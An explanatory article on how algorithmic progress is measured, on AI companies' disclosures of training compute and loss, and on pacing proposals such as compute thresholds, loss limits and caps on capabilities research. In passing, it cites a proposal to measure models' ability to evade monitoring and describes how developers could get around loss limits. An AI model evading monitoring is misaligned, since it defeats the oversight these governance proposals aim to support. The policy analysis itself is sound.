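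Gundlach and colleagues found the same difference in their extrapolations. They considered a series of models with one unchanging design, a transformer that uses only part of its weights for each token, and assumed that compute keeps growing at its historical rate. The efficiency of these models grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs but stays at about twice that of ordinary transformers. A fast yearly gain over an old method is therefore not evidence that researchers are still finding better methods.

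The distinction matters for forecasts of what happens if AI takes over AI research and improves its own methods faster than companies can add chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) explains that researchers usually measure algorithmic progress as a residual, the part of a capability gain that training compute doesn't explain. Economists measure productivity growth the same way, as the part of output growth that labor and capital don't explain. A forecast based on this residual normally assumes that better methods help equally at every scale. In the paper's extreme alternative, better methods add nothing once they have outgrown the available compute.

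Davidson expects a much smaller correction, because AI companies probably compare each new model with their own recent methods, not those of 2012. In the made-up example, correcting for scale lowers the log of the gain by only about a quarter. Nobody outside the companies knows whether real gains behave this way. For outsiders to find out, a company would have to train a small model with its new methods, measure its performance, and publish how much compute the old methods would have needed to match it.

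### Anthropic's training figures

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Pachocki's argument that companies should use pretraining loss to compare models and set shared safety standards.

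Kaplan (2026), now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the recent growth in capabilities. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that were ahead of every earlier model. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute.

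Such errors bias estimates of training efficiency, because efficiency is calculated as a residual and so includes any error in the compute figures. Suppose researchers know the compute of a 2024 model but overestimate that of a 2026 model threefold. If they calculate a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, the true gain is about 10-fold a year. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, warns that outside estimates can be wrong by a factor of 30, and that half of the models in one large dataset have no estimate at all. Anthropic's announcement only partly solves this problem, because it gives an upper limit for "most" models, which is not enough to calculate the efficiency of any particular one.

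Kaplan's figures also show how much the later stages of training matter. According to the summary of Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning.

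Some of this improvement probably comes from using more compute per answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3 can reason at length before they answer, and Ord found that longer answers accounted for most of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's improvement over its predecessor on three benchmarks. The index scores also come from different test settings. The comparison is good evidence that pretraining loss can fail to reflect large improvements, but it doesn't show how much of that improvement came from more efficient training.

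Kaplan proposes combining measurements of finished models' capabilities, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much of the work of developing new AI systems is already done by AI, rather than relying on a limit on loss alone. Independent evaluators with access to the companies' internal processes would take part. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a related set of measurements for the public, covering AI's share of AI research, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute between uses.

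### Whether raw compute is still useful

Raw training compute is a poor measure of capability when training efficiency changes quickly. If efficiency improves sixfold a year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. At the 2.7-fold yearly gain from the 2024 study, the same reduction will take 28 months. A legal threshold set at a fixed number of operations will therefore eventually stop covering models of a given capability, unless lawmakers keep lowering it.

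Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that planned AI laws in several countries relied on the assumption that AI would become more capable through larger pretraining runs. When Anthropic supported California's AI safety law, SB 53, it described a threshold of 10²⁶ operations as a starting point. According to IT之家, the company has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June 2026. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains its models more efficiently.

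The announcement also worried people who want international agreements to limit AI by monitoring large clusters of chips. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) argued that such agreements would fail sooner if clusters too small to monitor could train dangerous models. The user Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models could easily exclude the strongest ones. Nesov guessed that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to train. If methods have since become three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶ operations, and a stronger model would take more.

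Gundlach's results also support the case for limiting compute. If the largest efficiency gains appear only at large scale, a developer without many chips can't benefit fully from a better method, even if it is public. Limits on compute would then slow algorithmic progress too, and developers with few chips might not discover methods that work well only at large scale.

A single training run also uses only a small part of a company's compute. Josh You estimates in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026. Some of this pays for serving customers, but companies also need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods. A model can therefore take relatively little compute to train because the company had already used a great deal on research, and effective compute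 doesn't count the compute used for that research.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's total compute that goes to capabilities research. AI companies would regularly report how much compute they use for customers, safety research and capabilities research, and independent auditors would check the reports. Larsen and Dean estimate very roughly that limiting capabilities research to 15% of compute from January 2027 would delay a rapid, self-reinforcing acceleration of AI progress by a year. The limit would not need updating as training became more efficient, but auditors would have to decide which experiments count as capabilities research.

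Limits on pretraining loss would also adjust automatically for better pretraining methods, but companies could get around them. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a developer could build a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would predict ordinary text worse, and so have a higher loss, but it would be nearly as capable. Training compute is harder to disguise this way, but it also needs a standard definition. Developers can train with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers, and 8-bit operations take less work from the chip, so equal operation counts can represent different amounts of computing.
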